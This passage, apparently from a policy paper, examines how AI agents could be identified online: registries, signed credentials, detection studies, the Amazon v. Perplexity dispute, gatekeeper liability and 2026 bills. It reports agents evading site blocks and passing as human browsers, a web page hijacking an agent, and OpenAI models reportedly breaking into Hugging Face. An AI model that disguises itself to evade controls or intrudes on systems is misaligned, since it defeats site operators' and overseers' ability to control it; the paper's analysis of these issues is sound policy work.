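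Hadfield and colleagues think that industry could begin with existing standards, without a new law or government body. But they do not explain how the registry would verify the operator's claim about the model, or how thoroughly it would check the principal's identity. If the registry accepted an email address as proof of identity, it would offer little more than automatic issuance does.

An agent could combine the registry with Web Bot Auth by sending its pseudonym as an extra signed header, which the protocol allows. But if it signed with the same key everywhere, the hotel and the bookshop could match the key instead of the pseudonym. To prevent this, the agent would need a separate key and directory address for each counterparty. Software could manage these, but the agent would give up the single public identity that Web Bot Auth normally provides.

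### A hotel booking under each route

Suppose Ines, a hobbyist, runs OpenClaw on her desktop computer with a downloaded model. She asks the agent to reserve one room in Porto for two nights, at no more than €300. It mistakenly reserves twenty rooms under twenty made-up names, with payment due on arrival. Nobody arrives, and the hotel doesn't know whom to bill.

Under automatic issuance, OpenClaw's installer would have created a key and enrolled it in a few seconds. The hotel verifies the signature on each of the twenty reservations and accepts them all. It can later see from its logs that one key signed them all, which the guest names would not have revealed, and block that key. An investigator who goes to the issuer finds an enrolment date and perhaps the network address of Ines's home connection. Her internet provider might supply a name under a court order. But the hotel's own logs would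 probably have contained the same address, so the credential has done little to identify her. Chan and colleagues reach a similar view in a scenario about scam calls. They expect IDs to save investigators time but not necessarily to reveal anything investigators could not have found otherwise.

Under the registry, Ines has shown identity documents once, and her agent gives the hotel a pseudonym that the registry confirms. If the hotel asks about the agent's authority, it learns that the agent may make only one booking, for up to €300, and can refuse the second reservation. This could prevent the loss, whereas tracing only helps afterwards. But if the agent had reserved one room at each of twenty hotels, each hotel would have seen a different pseudonym and an apparently normal booking, and only the registry could have connected them.

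Once the hotel shows that it suffered a loss, it can get Ines's name through legal process. The investigator then has someone to question, but still can't tell whether she gave a careless instruction, the model misread a careful one, or a web page hijacked the agent. Any detailed logs are on her computer, where she can edit or delete them.

| What the investigator asks | Automatic issuance | Registry of people |
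|---|---|---|
| Did one key sign all twenty reservations? | Yes | Yes |
| Who answers for the agent? | Perhaps a network address, from the issuer | Ines, by name, after legal process |
| Did she authorise twenty rooms? | No evidence | The recorded limit suggests not |
| Which model was running, with what safeguards? | No evidence | Only what Ines declared |

### Easy credentials and strict ones

Chan and colleagues' automatic service would let in nearly everyone who runs an agent, as intended, so a hotel could infer little from the credential. Suppose that, of 1,000 locally run agents, 10 belong to people who intend fraud and 990 to lawful operators. If nine in ten of each group get a free automatic credential, 900 agents hold one, and 9 of those belong to fraudsters. That is 1%, the same proportion as among all the agents, so a hotel that sees the credential learns nothing about whether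 the operator is honest.

Now suppose that a registry demands identity documents, and that 60% of lawful operators but only 10% of fraudsters get a credential. Of the 595 agents with a credential, one belongs to a fraudster, or about 0.17%. A hotel would have good reason to trust the credential. But 405 agents have no credential, and 396 of them belong to lawful operators. A hotel that turned those agents away would refuse 44 lawful customers for each fraudster.

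The balance depends on how many lawful operators the registry loses, and nobody knows that number. Some would lack suitable documents or live in a country the registry doesn't serve, and others would object to registering. A registry that got 95% of lawful operators through and still stopped 90% of fraudsters would be far more attractive. It would also need to distinguish people who intend fraud from those who don't, which an identity document doesn't do directly. Requiring one affects fraudsters mostly because they are reluctant to give their names.

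A credential that is easy to get can become informative with age. If a key has signed harmless requests for two years, a site has some reason to trust it, and its owner has a reputation to lose. But a fraudster can always start with a new key, so sites would have to be wary of every newcomer, including honest ones. According to the IETF's minutes, Mark Nottingham, who had helped start the work on Web Bot Auth, told the Montréal meeting that reputation would build up over time and could concentrate traffic among established bots.

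Charging money is another way to make credentials harder to get in bulk. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), the anonymous alternative before the IETF, describes an issuer that vets operators under a published policy, such as requiring a $100 payment. At that price, 1,000 credentials would cost a spammer $100,000. The fee would be steep for a hobbyist who wanted to book one hotel room, and it would hardly matter to someone planning a single large fraud.

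Under this design, a site can confirm that the issuer vetted the agent but cannot tell which of the issuer's customers it is dealing with. The site can limit how many requests each agent makes, but it cannot keep a list of banned agents or audit what any one of them did. Rescorla and Barnes accept this in exchange for anonymity. The design may suit sites that worry about volume, but it cannot make an untethered agent traceable. The hotel in Porto, for example, could have limited each agent to two reservations but would have had no way to find Ines.

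Several of the proposals respond to the conflict by requiring more proof when more is at stake. Singh proposes that hosts offer several levels of assurance, from possession of a key, through control of a domain, to a verified legal identity. Chan and colleagues would reserve requirements for settings such as large financial transactions and services that contact people. This seems to be the most workable compromise, since it lets a home user's agent read web pages and make small purchases with an automatic key. But it is weak against harm done through many small transactions. Each of Ines's twenty reservations was modest, so a hotel that asked for a verified identity only above €1,000 would have accepted them all with just a key.

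### Lent and stolen credentials

A strict registry can establish who obtained a credential, but that person may let somebody else use it. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. The agent with the credential can make the purchase and pass on the goods, and the seller sees nothing irregular. Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation. This would restrain Ines, who wants to keep using hers, but not someone who registers an agent only to sell the credential.

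A registry could limit how many agents each person registers, but lawful users may have good reasons to run several. Software agents are also easy to copy. If Ines copies her OpenClaw folder to a laptop, the private key may go with it, and two agents would then sign with the same key. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system to keep track of agents that people copy, split or merge. A deployer can record some of these changes as they happen, but on home machines the registry would depend on the operator to report them.

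An agent's signing key is especially vulnerable to theft because it has to be available whenever the agent makes a request. On a home computer, the key may be on the same disk as the agent, which opens unfamiliar web pages and runs commands. The owner can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a separate program that signs requests but never reveals it. An intruder who controlled the agent could still get signatures from that program, but could not copy the key.

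Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key everywhere at once. The owner removes the key from the directory, and each site stops accepting it when that site's stored copy of the directory expires. The sample directory in Meunier and Major's text allows a site to keep its copy for a day. Singh recommends a few minutes for shared directories, and Singh's own software defaults to 300 seconds. A shorter limit doesn't help until the owner notices the theft, which may take a while if the agent runs unattended.

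Strict issuance makes these problems worse in one respect. A fraudster has little reason to steal a key that anyone can get for free. But a credential that counterparties accept because a registry has checked a real person's documents is worth stealing or buying, and any misuse is then traced to that person. Chan and colleagues warn of false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed, and they advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. If a thief had made the twenty reservations with Ines's key, the hotel's records would look the same, and her best defence would be logs on her own computer, which she could have altered.

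## Whether websites can recognise an agent that shows no credential

A website that requires a credential from agents has to be able to tell agents from people, because people also arrive without one. If an agent can pass for a person using an ordinary browser, its operator can ignore the requirement, which will then bind only operators who choose to declare their agents.

### Interfaces for programs, pages for people

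A business that offers a programming interface (API) can give each customer a key and reject any request without one. It doesn't need to work out whether the caller is an agent, a simple script or a person typing commands, because all of them need a key. The business can easily add a credential requirement by withholding the key until someone registers for it under their own name. But a key shows only whose account is in use. If the law set stricter requirements for agents than for accounting software, the business would have to rely on the customer to say which of the two was calling.

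Anyone with a browser can open a shop's web pages. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical commentary, explains that an agent uses software attached to the browser to read the page, press the buttons and fill in the forms that the shop built for people. The page in effect becomes a programming interface that needs neither a key nor the shop's agreement. If the agent also shares the user's cookies and saved passwords, it looks to the shop like a logged-in customer.

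Businesses are now building separate channels for agents. In January 2026 Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol, which lets agents search a shop's catalogue, fill a basket and pay. Shopify, Target and Walmart helped to develop it, according to WorkOS's *AI agents now make up the majority of web traffic* (2026). A shop could demand a credential from every agent that uses the protocol. But an agent it refuses can use the shop's ordinary pages instead unless the shop closes those too, as Chan and colleagues recognised in 2024.

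Sorting visitors into people and agents is also getting harder in principle, because a person and an agent can share a single visit. Chrome has had an "auto browse" mode on desktop computers since January 2026, so a customer may choose a pair of shoes themselves and leave the checkout to Google's Gemini model. Google has said that websites will be able to identify Gemini's sessions, but another browser maker might not offer the same.

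### What the traffic figures count

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bots had overtaken people online. WorkOS, which sells identity software to developers, reports that Cloudflare's public dashboard put automated requests at 57.5% of all requests for web pages. The title of its article claims more than this figure supports. The 57.5% covers every kind of automated request, including search engines' indexing and the crawlers that collect training data for AI models. WorkOS gives no separate share for agents acting for users.

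Cloudflare's own staff also blur the distinction between agent traffic and non-human traffic in general. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that agent traffic has crossed a historic threshold, but their figure, more than half of traffic, is for all non-human traffic. They also report that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for AI training.

These percentages count requests, not visitors or purchases. WorkOS says a person shopping for running shoes may look at five sites, while an agent may visit hundreds or thousands. Suppose a person's errand takes 5 page requests and an agent's takes 500. If people handed one errand in a hundred to an agent, agents would do 1% of the shopping but make about half the requests, since that one errand would produce 500 and the other 99 would produce 495.

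According to Weiss and colleagues, Cloudflare's network handles traffic for 36% of the most-visited websites and more than 20% of the web overall. Those sites chose Cloudflare, often to keep bots out, so they may not be typical. Other companies' counts also differ. One estimate put bots at 51% of web traffic in 2024, two years before the crossover that Prince announced.

HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, reported that traffic from AI agents grew by about 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold. WorkOS, which repeats the figure, gives neither the share of traffic that came from agents at the start nor the number of websites HUMAN observes. If agents had started at one request in 100,000, they would still make fewer than one in 1,000 after an eightyfold rise.

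There appears to be no published count of how much agent traffic is cryptographically signed. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) offers a little evidence from seven agents that operate web browsers. Four of them, including both open-source ones, did not take part in Web Bot Auth, the signature protocol that sites are starting to use. Agents that do take part may still leave some requests unsigned.

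All the traffic counts miss agents that pass for people. A company can count a request as automated only if it recognises it as such, so the human 42.5% includes any requests from these agents. A regulator would most want to know how many agents go unrecognised, and nobody can work that out from these figures.

### Tests on known visitors

Researchers can measure how often agents escape detection if they know in advance whether each visitor is a person or an agent. In 2026, two university teams made sure they knew this by building their own websites and sending people and agents to them.

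Wang and colleagues tested five commercial agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta, and two open-source ones, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, split among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers. The website recorded technical details of each browser, such as screen size and fonts, and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. The team trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

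The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of visitors placed in a category who belong there with the share of that category's members the classifier found. A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser details alone, 0.9994 using behaviour alone, and 1.0000 using both. One difference in behaviour was that people typed more slowly and less evenly than any of the agents.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on six agents, 30 people and three conventional web crawlers. Their site had test pages with forms, buttons and scrolling panels, and it also recorded the timing of requests and details of the network connection. The classifier was equally accurate, identifying every agent and every person correctly.

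Recognising agents would be harder on a real website. When Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task it had not trained on, the behavioural score fell as low as 0.63. Some of that drop may come from confusing one agent with another, which wouldn't matter to a shop that only needs to tell agents from people. Adding browser details brought the score back to at least 0.93. But most of the agents ran on a few laboratory machines while the students used their own, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the laboratory's computers. An agent on a home computer would show the same screen size and fonts as its owner.

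Both teams also tested their classifiers only on agents that the classifiers had been trained to recognise. Neither team tested later versions of those agents, and Wang and colleagues did not design their classifier to identify unfamiliar ones. No agent in either study tried to avoid detection. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person convincingly would be costly, but they left testing this to future work and concede that their method would miss a perfect imitation.

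That matters a good deal for open-weight agents, although neither team ran a model locally. The model probably makes little difference to detection, because the surrounding software does the typing and clicking. When Wang and colleagues read Skyvern's source code, they found instructions that matched the typing they had measured. If an operator leaves that code unchanged, the agent will be as recognisable on the operator's own machine as it was in the laboratory. But operators of open-source agents can change the code, and nobody has measured how recognisable the modified agents would be.

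Detection also takes time. Wang and colleagues' combined classifier needed about a minute of activity before its score levelled off. In Kang and colleagues' test, the score after three requests was only a little above 0.6. A site can watch a customer browse for a minute before accepting payment, but not a visitor who reads one page and leaves.

Defences already in use may do much worse. Wang and colleagues switched on the bot controls that Cloudflare gives its customers free, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Cloudflare stopped only Meta's Manus, which was on Cloudflare's list of verified bots and had probably identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the agents running on the team's own machines kept working. A locally run agent with a local model sends no requests from a company server that could reveal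 it. The team did not test Cloudflare's paid products, which may be better.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites set to tell people from programs, are an older defence. Wang and colleagues note that browsing agents can now solve them, so a solved CAPTCHA is weak evidence that the visitor is a person. Neither study measured how often agents succeed or people fail, so we can't compare CAPTCHA error rates with those of the behavioural tests.

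The earlier coverage calculation assumed that services recognise 70% of agents without credentials, which gave coverage of about 10% for harms that depend on a single dealing. Coverage would fall to about 2% if services recognised only one in seven of these agents, and rise to 15% if they recognised all of them. The studies make a recognition rate above 70% plausible for unmodified agents on a site with a well-trained detector, but they give no rate for agents whose operators are trying to hide them.

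### How many people a detector would block

Kang and colleagues' classifier didn't mistake any of 30 people for agents, but the sample is too small to show that it never would. If it wrongly flagged one person in ten, it would still make no mistakes on a sample of 30 about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04), so the test can't firmly rule out an error rate a little below 10%.

Wang and colleagues had 546 human sessions, of which about 109 would have been in the test set. An error rate of 2.7% would produce 109 correct results in a row about 5% of the time. Even this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because the sessions came from only 56 people, all undergraduates.

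When most visitors are people, a detector with a small error rate can still wrongly flag many of them. Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day, 10,000 of them from agents without credentials, and its detector catches 95% of those agents. These numbers are invented, and the only one that changes in the table is how often the detector wrongly flags a person.

| People wrongly flagged | Agents blocked per day | People blocked per day | People as a share of everyone blocked |
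|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 2.7% | 9,500 | 26,730 | 74% |

At an error rate of 1%, the shop turns away slightly more people than agents. If agents made 20% of the visits instead of 1%, people would be only 4% of those blocked, but the shop would still lose 8,000 human visits a day. The shop could make the detector more cautious, but it would then let more agents through.

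The mistakes would probably also affect some people more than others. Someone who moves around a page with the keyboard, or whose password manager fills in forms, might look like an agent. If many shops bought the same detector, they could all turn that person away.

### Amazon and the Comet browser

The question of whether an agent must identify itself has already reached American courts. Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has an AI assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. The browser runs on the user's own computer, and the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the page.

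Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before Perplexity released its assistant, Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to label Comet in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

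The label was the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each website to identify itself. Comet's string identified it as Chrome, which Amazon called posing as a human customer. Educated Guesswork replies that other browsers built on Chrome's code, such as Vivaldi and Brave, often do the same because websites mishandle unfamiliar browsers. The string is self-reported, so it helps a website recognise an agent only when the operator is willing to be recognised.

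Amazon alleged that it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a person's. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon blocked Comet with a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, but Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Perplexity's Comet out of Amazon's store during the case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, put the order on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

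On 4 August 2026 the appeals court threw out the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the reasoning. The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and the court reasoned that the user was the one accessing Amazon's. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's; only the browser on the user's machine did. The assistant could not be the one gaining access because the law applies to persons and the assistant is a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make users criminals.

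On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Comet out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the August ruling stands.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September. The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing either, yet Amazon was evidently able to recognise it. A site with enough resources can sometimes recognise a particular product it is looking for, even if that product doesn't identify itself.

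No court in the dispute has decided whether an agent must identify itself. The August ruling concerns only what counts as access under the two hacking laws, on the facts about Comet. In a footnote, the judges left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes the footnote in comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). For now, any duty to declare an agent on Amazon comes from the account holder's contract with Amazon. A general duty would probably need a new law.

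The court's reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to a locally run agent. At the appeal hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that Perplexity must be the one gaining access because the assistant stops working when it loses its connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could have shipped a smaller model to run on the user's machine, and the assistant would then keep working without that connection. OpenClaw already works this way when it uses a downloaded model. No company sends it instructions, so the user is the obvious person for Amazon to pursue.

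### Proof of personhood for everyone

A site could ask every visitor for a credential instead of trying to detect agents. Agents would show an agent credential, and people would show a personhood credential, a digital token from an issuer that has checked that the holder is a real person. A well-designed token would confirm this without revealing the holder's name, and the issuer would allow each person only one. The site could then refuse any visitor who showed neither credential.

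Requiring a token from a different person for each account would work best against people who want many accounts. Someone who wanted ten thousand for a fraud would need tokens from ten thousand people. Stealing or buying that many is possible, but much harder than starting more copies of a program.

The token does little about a single agent working for a single person, because it proves that a person exists, not that the person is at the keyboard. An agent like Comet already works with its user's cookies and passwords, and it could use a token stored in the same browser. The site could require the user to confirm each purchase, for example with a fingerprint on their phone. That would show that somebody approved the purchase, but they might have done so without looking, and the agent might have done everything else.

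Websites could also check the visitor's software. The browser or device would certify that it was running an approved program, and a home-made agent would fail the check. Educated Guesswork objects to such schemes because they let websites decide which software people may use. The objection is especially strong here, since people who run their own agents want to choose their own software.

Requiring proof from every visitor also puts most of the work on humans, who are not the visitors the shop wants to screen. In the invented shop above, 990,000 human visits a day would need a token so that the shop could screen 10,000 visits by agents. That might be reasonable for opening an account or making a large transfer, but it seems out of proportion for reading a page or buying a book.

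### The account holder

A shop that mainly wants to know who will pay for any damage may not need to recognise agents. When an agent orders through a customer's account, the shop usually has a name, a delivery address and a payment card, whether the agent runs on a commercial model, a downloaded one or no model at all. The shop can suspend the account or pursue its holder without first proving that software placed the order.

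This covers many of the careless operators who would have registered their agents anyway. In the earlier example, Ines's agent booked twenty hotel rooms by mistake. If the hotel had taken bookings only from accounts with a verified name, it could have found her without an agent credential.

It also puts legal risk on ordinary users, who may not know that a site's terms forbid their software. In the comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman expects no easy answer, writing that people can't research their permission to visit every website, but that Amazon had made its wishes about agents very clear and there is a case for the law to respect them.

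An account identifies a person only as reliably as the check made when it was opened. Many forums and email services require little or no identifying information, and an agent may be able to open accounts there by itself. Accounts that identify a person more reliably often do so through a payment card, and so depend on the bank's identity check. If the operator stole the account or paid somebody to open it, it identifies the wrong person, as a stolen agent credential would.

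An account also doesn't show the shop in advance what an agent may do, as a credential with a spending limit could. The shop sees an order from a known customer and learns of any mistake by the agent when the customer complains. An agent whose owner has died could keep ordering in the owner's name until the card expired, and the shop would have no reason to look more closely.

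## Whether businesses would turn such agents away

A shop that notices an agent has no credential still has to decide whether to refuse it, and refusing means losing a sale. People were asking when the law should make businesses turn wrongdoers away long before AI agents existed.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied liability for private parties who could have disrupted somebody else's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The parties Kraakman had mainly in mind were lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applies the same framework to the internet and quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such liability. In paraphrase:

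1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have no reason of their own to stop it, or too little.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties. Applying the conditions leads to different conclusions for an online merchant, a website that offers free accounts, and a telephone service that supplies numbers and carries calls.

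Whether penalties deter the misconduct depends more on the operator than on the business. If the victim can find the operator, as the hotel in Porto could have found Ines through a registry, there is less reason to involve anyone else. The first condition holds when the operator is hiding or has disappeared and the harm is serious, as in a telephone scam that empties somebody's savings or money laundering through a merchant's gift cards. Most of what an agent does on a website, such as reading pages or posting comments, is not serious enough.

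The merchant has the strongest reasons of its own to refuse such agents, because it can lose goods to a fraudulent order (card-network rules determine whether the merchant or a bank bears the loss). It has much less reason to care whether a buyer later uses the goods to harm someone else. A website will defend itself against agents that overload its servers, but it loses little if an agent uses a free account to deceive people elsewhere. A telephone service may earn money from a scammer's calls to another company's customers. So a legal rule would add the most incentive for the telephone service and the least for a merchant protecting its own stock.

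The third condition is the hardest to meet. Many merchants sell the same goods, and an agent needs only one that will sell to it. Websites are just as easy to replace, apart from a few very large ones such as Amazon. Phone carriers are harder to avoid, because a call to an ordinary phone has to reach the victim's own carrier, whichever company the scammer used. Since 2021, American carriers have had to refuse calls that come directly from a phone company missing from a federal robocall database. Neither company needs to know whether the caller is a person or a program. Scammers can still switch to a messaging app.

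Detection is relatively easy for a telephone service, which can check a customer's identity once, when they take out a number, without asking whether software will make the calls. A merchant can check account holders in the same way. A website that anyone can read without an account would have to rely on detectors that sometimes mistake people for agents, so it would also burden innocent visitors the most. On Kraakman's conditions, then, the telephone service is the best candidate of the three for a legal duty and the open website is the worst.

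Kraakman also sorted gatekeepers by how closely they supervise. In Zittrain's summary, a "chaperone" watches over a client through a long relationship, while a "bouncer" refuses people on simple grounds. An accountant who knows a client's books can be a chaperone, but a shop that deals with an agent for two minutes can only be a bouncer. A credential would give the shop something simple to check.

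### Whether businesses would ask unprompted

There is a reasonable case that businesses would turn such agents away without a legal duty to do so. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose AI-run companies called A-corps, listed in a public register. A counterparty could use the register to confirm that an agent belongs to an A-corp and may commit it to, say, $10,000. They expect strong demand for these checks from businesses that extend credit or provide services over time, since those businesses need to know they could recover their money later.

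The history of commerce gives some reason to think businesses would turn such agents away. Firms in the United States have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that neither side would willingly enter a contract if the firm couldn't sue or be sued. Credit-rating agencies also need legal identities to attach their records to. Hadfield and Koh think markets will need something similar for agents, though they note that an agent might erase or falsify its record.

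The argument is strongest when the business performs before it is paid, as the hotel in Porto did when it held twenty rooms for guests who would pay on arrival. But the hotel could have protected itself by taking a deposit, without asking who or what was booking. Any seller that collects payment before it delivers has less use for a credential. A deposit doesn't protect people the agent harms elsewhere, though.

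Large companies could push smaller ones into asking agents for identification. For instance, a change in Cloudflare's default settings would affect many sites whose owners had never considered the question. But large companies have their own reasons for wanting identification, which may not match the public's. A shop may want to block a rival's shopping assistant more than it wants to block a fraudster who pays.

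*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a registration system meant to sustain itself without government mandates. The standard tier, one level above a basic identifier, would give registered agents legal protections such as limited liability. Operators in the top tier would also post a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and adopt a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. Insurers could use the registry's information to price an agent's risk, and the availability of insurance would attract more registrations.

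This gives a careful business good reasons to register its agents. It offers much less to an operator whom nobody can find, because someone who does not expect to be sued has little use for limited liability. Werbach's incentives therefore seem likely to bring in many of the operators who would comply with a mandate anyway, with less coercion than a mandate, and to leave the rest unregistered.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that counterparties' demand for credentials will be enough. Some agents will present false credentials. Some counterparties, such as the buyer of illegal goods or a launderer's business partner, want anonymity, and when both sides of a deal prefer secrecy, neither will ask for a credential. Victims who never chose to deal with the agent can't ask for one either. The most common case may be the honest business that would rather not know who it is dealing with, because a check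 costs money to build, delays the sale and drives away agents whose operators won't identify themselves, and because a business that never checked can say it didn't know.

American law has rewarded this kind of ignorance before, in two early cases that Zittrain describes about defamation on online services. In 1991 a court found CompuServe not liable for a newsletter it carried because the company had no reason to know what was in it. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because it had tried to screen out objectionable messages. The second court recognised that services might screen less to avoid liability, and Congress overrode its decision in 1996. A law that made shops liable only for agents they had recognised could create the same incentive, and the easiest way for a shop to avoid liability would be to switch off its detector.

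### What a refusal costs

A simple calculation shows how far self-interest goes. Suppose that a sale earns a shop $5, and that an agent without a credential causes the shop a $100 loss 2% of the time. The loss averages $2 a sale, so accepting the agent still pays $3:

5 − (0.02 × 100) = 3

A shop that turns the agent away gives up $3. With these invented numbers, refusal pays only if the loss happens more than 5% of the time, or if each loss exceeds $250. Voluntary checks would therefore probably appear first among sellers of expensive goods that are easy to resell, while a sock shop could reasonably do without them.

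Now suppose that one sale in a thousand also helps the agent to do $10,000 of harm to somebody else. That averages $10 a sale. If the shop doesn't have to pay for it, accepting the agent still earns $3, even though the shop and the victim together are $7 worse off. If the shop is liable for the harm, it bears the $7 loss itself:

5 − (0.02 × 100) − (0.001 × 10,000) = −7

Refusal is now the better choice only if the shop expects to pay for more than 30% of the harm. Otherwise it will go on accepting agents. Victims may well recover less than that, since the victim of an unidentified agent would first have to find out where the agent had shopped. Liability also does less to deter a business with few assets, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

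| What the seller has to pay for | Average result of accepting the agent |
|---|---|
| Its own losses only | Gains $3 |
| Its own losses and all the harm to others | Loses $7 |
| The same, but victims recover in only one case in five | Gains $1 |
| The same, but the seller has only $2,000 to lose | Gains $1 |

If large shops refuse agents and tiny ones do not, the trade moves to sellers that victims gain little by suing. A legislature could prevent this by requiring insurance, but it would have to apply the requirement to every small seller.

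The calculation also assumes that the shop knows which customers are agents. If it relies on a detector, some of the customers flagged will be people. A fully liable shop saves $7 by refusing an agent and loses $5 in earnings by refusing a person, so refusing everyone the detector flags is worthwhile only if more than 5/12 of them (about 42%) are agents. In the earlier example of a shop with a million visits a day, 49% of blocked visitors were agents when the detector wrongly flagged 1% of people, so refusal would have been barely worthwhile if each of those visitors had been about to buy something. At an error rate of 2.7%, only 26% were agents, and the shop would have done better to serve everyone and pay for the harm.

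A shop deciding whether to turn a customer away has no reason to consider what an honest customer would lose. Zittrain cites an argument by the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani that strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, would make online gatekeepers refuse too much. Courts and legislatures may not accept strict liability for shops. Hadfield and Koh note, in discussing the people behind agents, that few legal regimes make anyone liable for what they could not foresee or control. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to a shop that sold a server rack to an apparently ordinary customer. The more likely rule would hold a seller liable if it knew or should have known, which comes close to a duty to check.

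### The first shop to ask

A shop that would gain if every seller demanded credentials may still lose by being the first to demand them. Suppose that agents with a credential cause the $100 loss only 0.5% of the time, so that serving one earns $4.50 on average. A shop that demands a credential earns that amount from each agent that comes back with one and nothing from the others. Since accepting every agent earns an average of $3 per agent, the shop gains from the demand only if more than two-thirds of the agents come back with a credential.

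How many agents come back with a credential depends on whether the shop's rivals also ask for one. If no other shop asks, the agent can buy the same socks elsewhere within seconds. If only 20% come back, the shop earns an average of 90 cents for each agent that tries to buy, instead of the $3 it could have earned by not asking. If every rival asks too, most lawful operators will have obtained a credential, and perhaps 90% of agents will show one, which raises the shop's average to $4.05.

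At that point the shop also has a selfish reason to refuse the remaining 10%. Out of 1,000 agents, 20 cause a loss. On average, 4.5 of those are among the 900 with credentials and 15.5 are among the other 100, so each agent without a credential costs the shop $15.50 in expected losses on a $5 sale. Shops might therefore keep refusing these agents voluntarily once refusal was common, but no shop gains by being the first to refuse.

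Businesses would have reason to turn away agents without a credential only if the credential were fairly strict. If nearly every operator could get one automatically, the loss rate would stay at 2%, and a shop could never gain by asking for it.

HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, spread despite a similar though milder problem. A site that adopted it had to obtain and maintain a certificate, and many visitors noticed no difference, so a site that did nothing lost little to its rivals. Browser makers changed this. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. A site without HTTPS now looked worse to Chrome users than competitors that had it, and by then it could get a certificate free from Let's Encrypt.

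A comparable push for agent credentials would have to come from companies that stand between many shops and their visitors. If Cloudflare challenged unsigned agents by default, no single shop would have to go first. But while a browser can tell with certainty whether a connection is encrypted, Cloudflare's free controls let through most of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested. Challenging agents would also annoy a shop's customers, who can leave, whereas Chrome's label embarrassed site owners, who wanted visitors and could fix the problem.

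Chrome's label let people continue to the page, and shops could likewise still serve agents without a credential. They could do so on worse terms, such as payment in advance or a limit on order size. In the example, a $2 surcharge would cover the shop's own expected loss and keep some of the sales that a refusal would lose. The surcharge would give lawful operators a small reason to get a credential, but it would hardly matter to a fraudster using a stolen card.

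### What the law required in late 2026

A legal duty would also bind a shop's competitors, at least those in the same country. But none of the prominent American bills and proposals of 2026 would require ordinary businesses to check the credentials of agents that come to them as customers.

The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 9 September, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write standards for finding agents on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates each one, and revoking its access. According to *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026), the agency would have a year after enactment to produce the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations. But federal agencies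 and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

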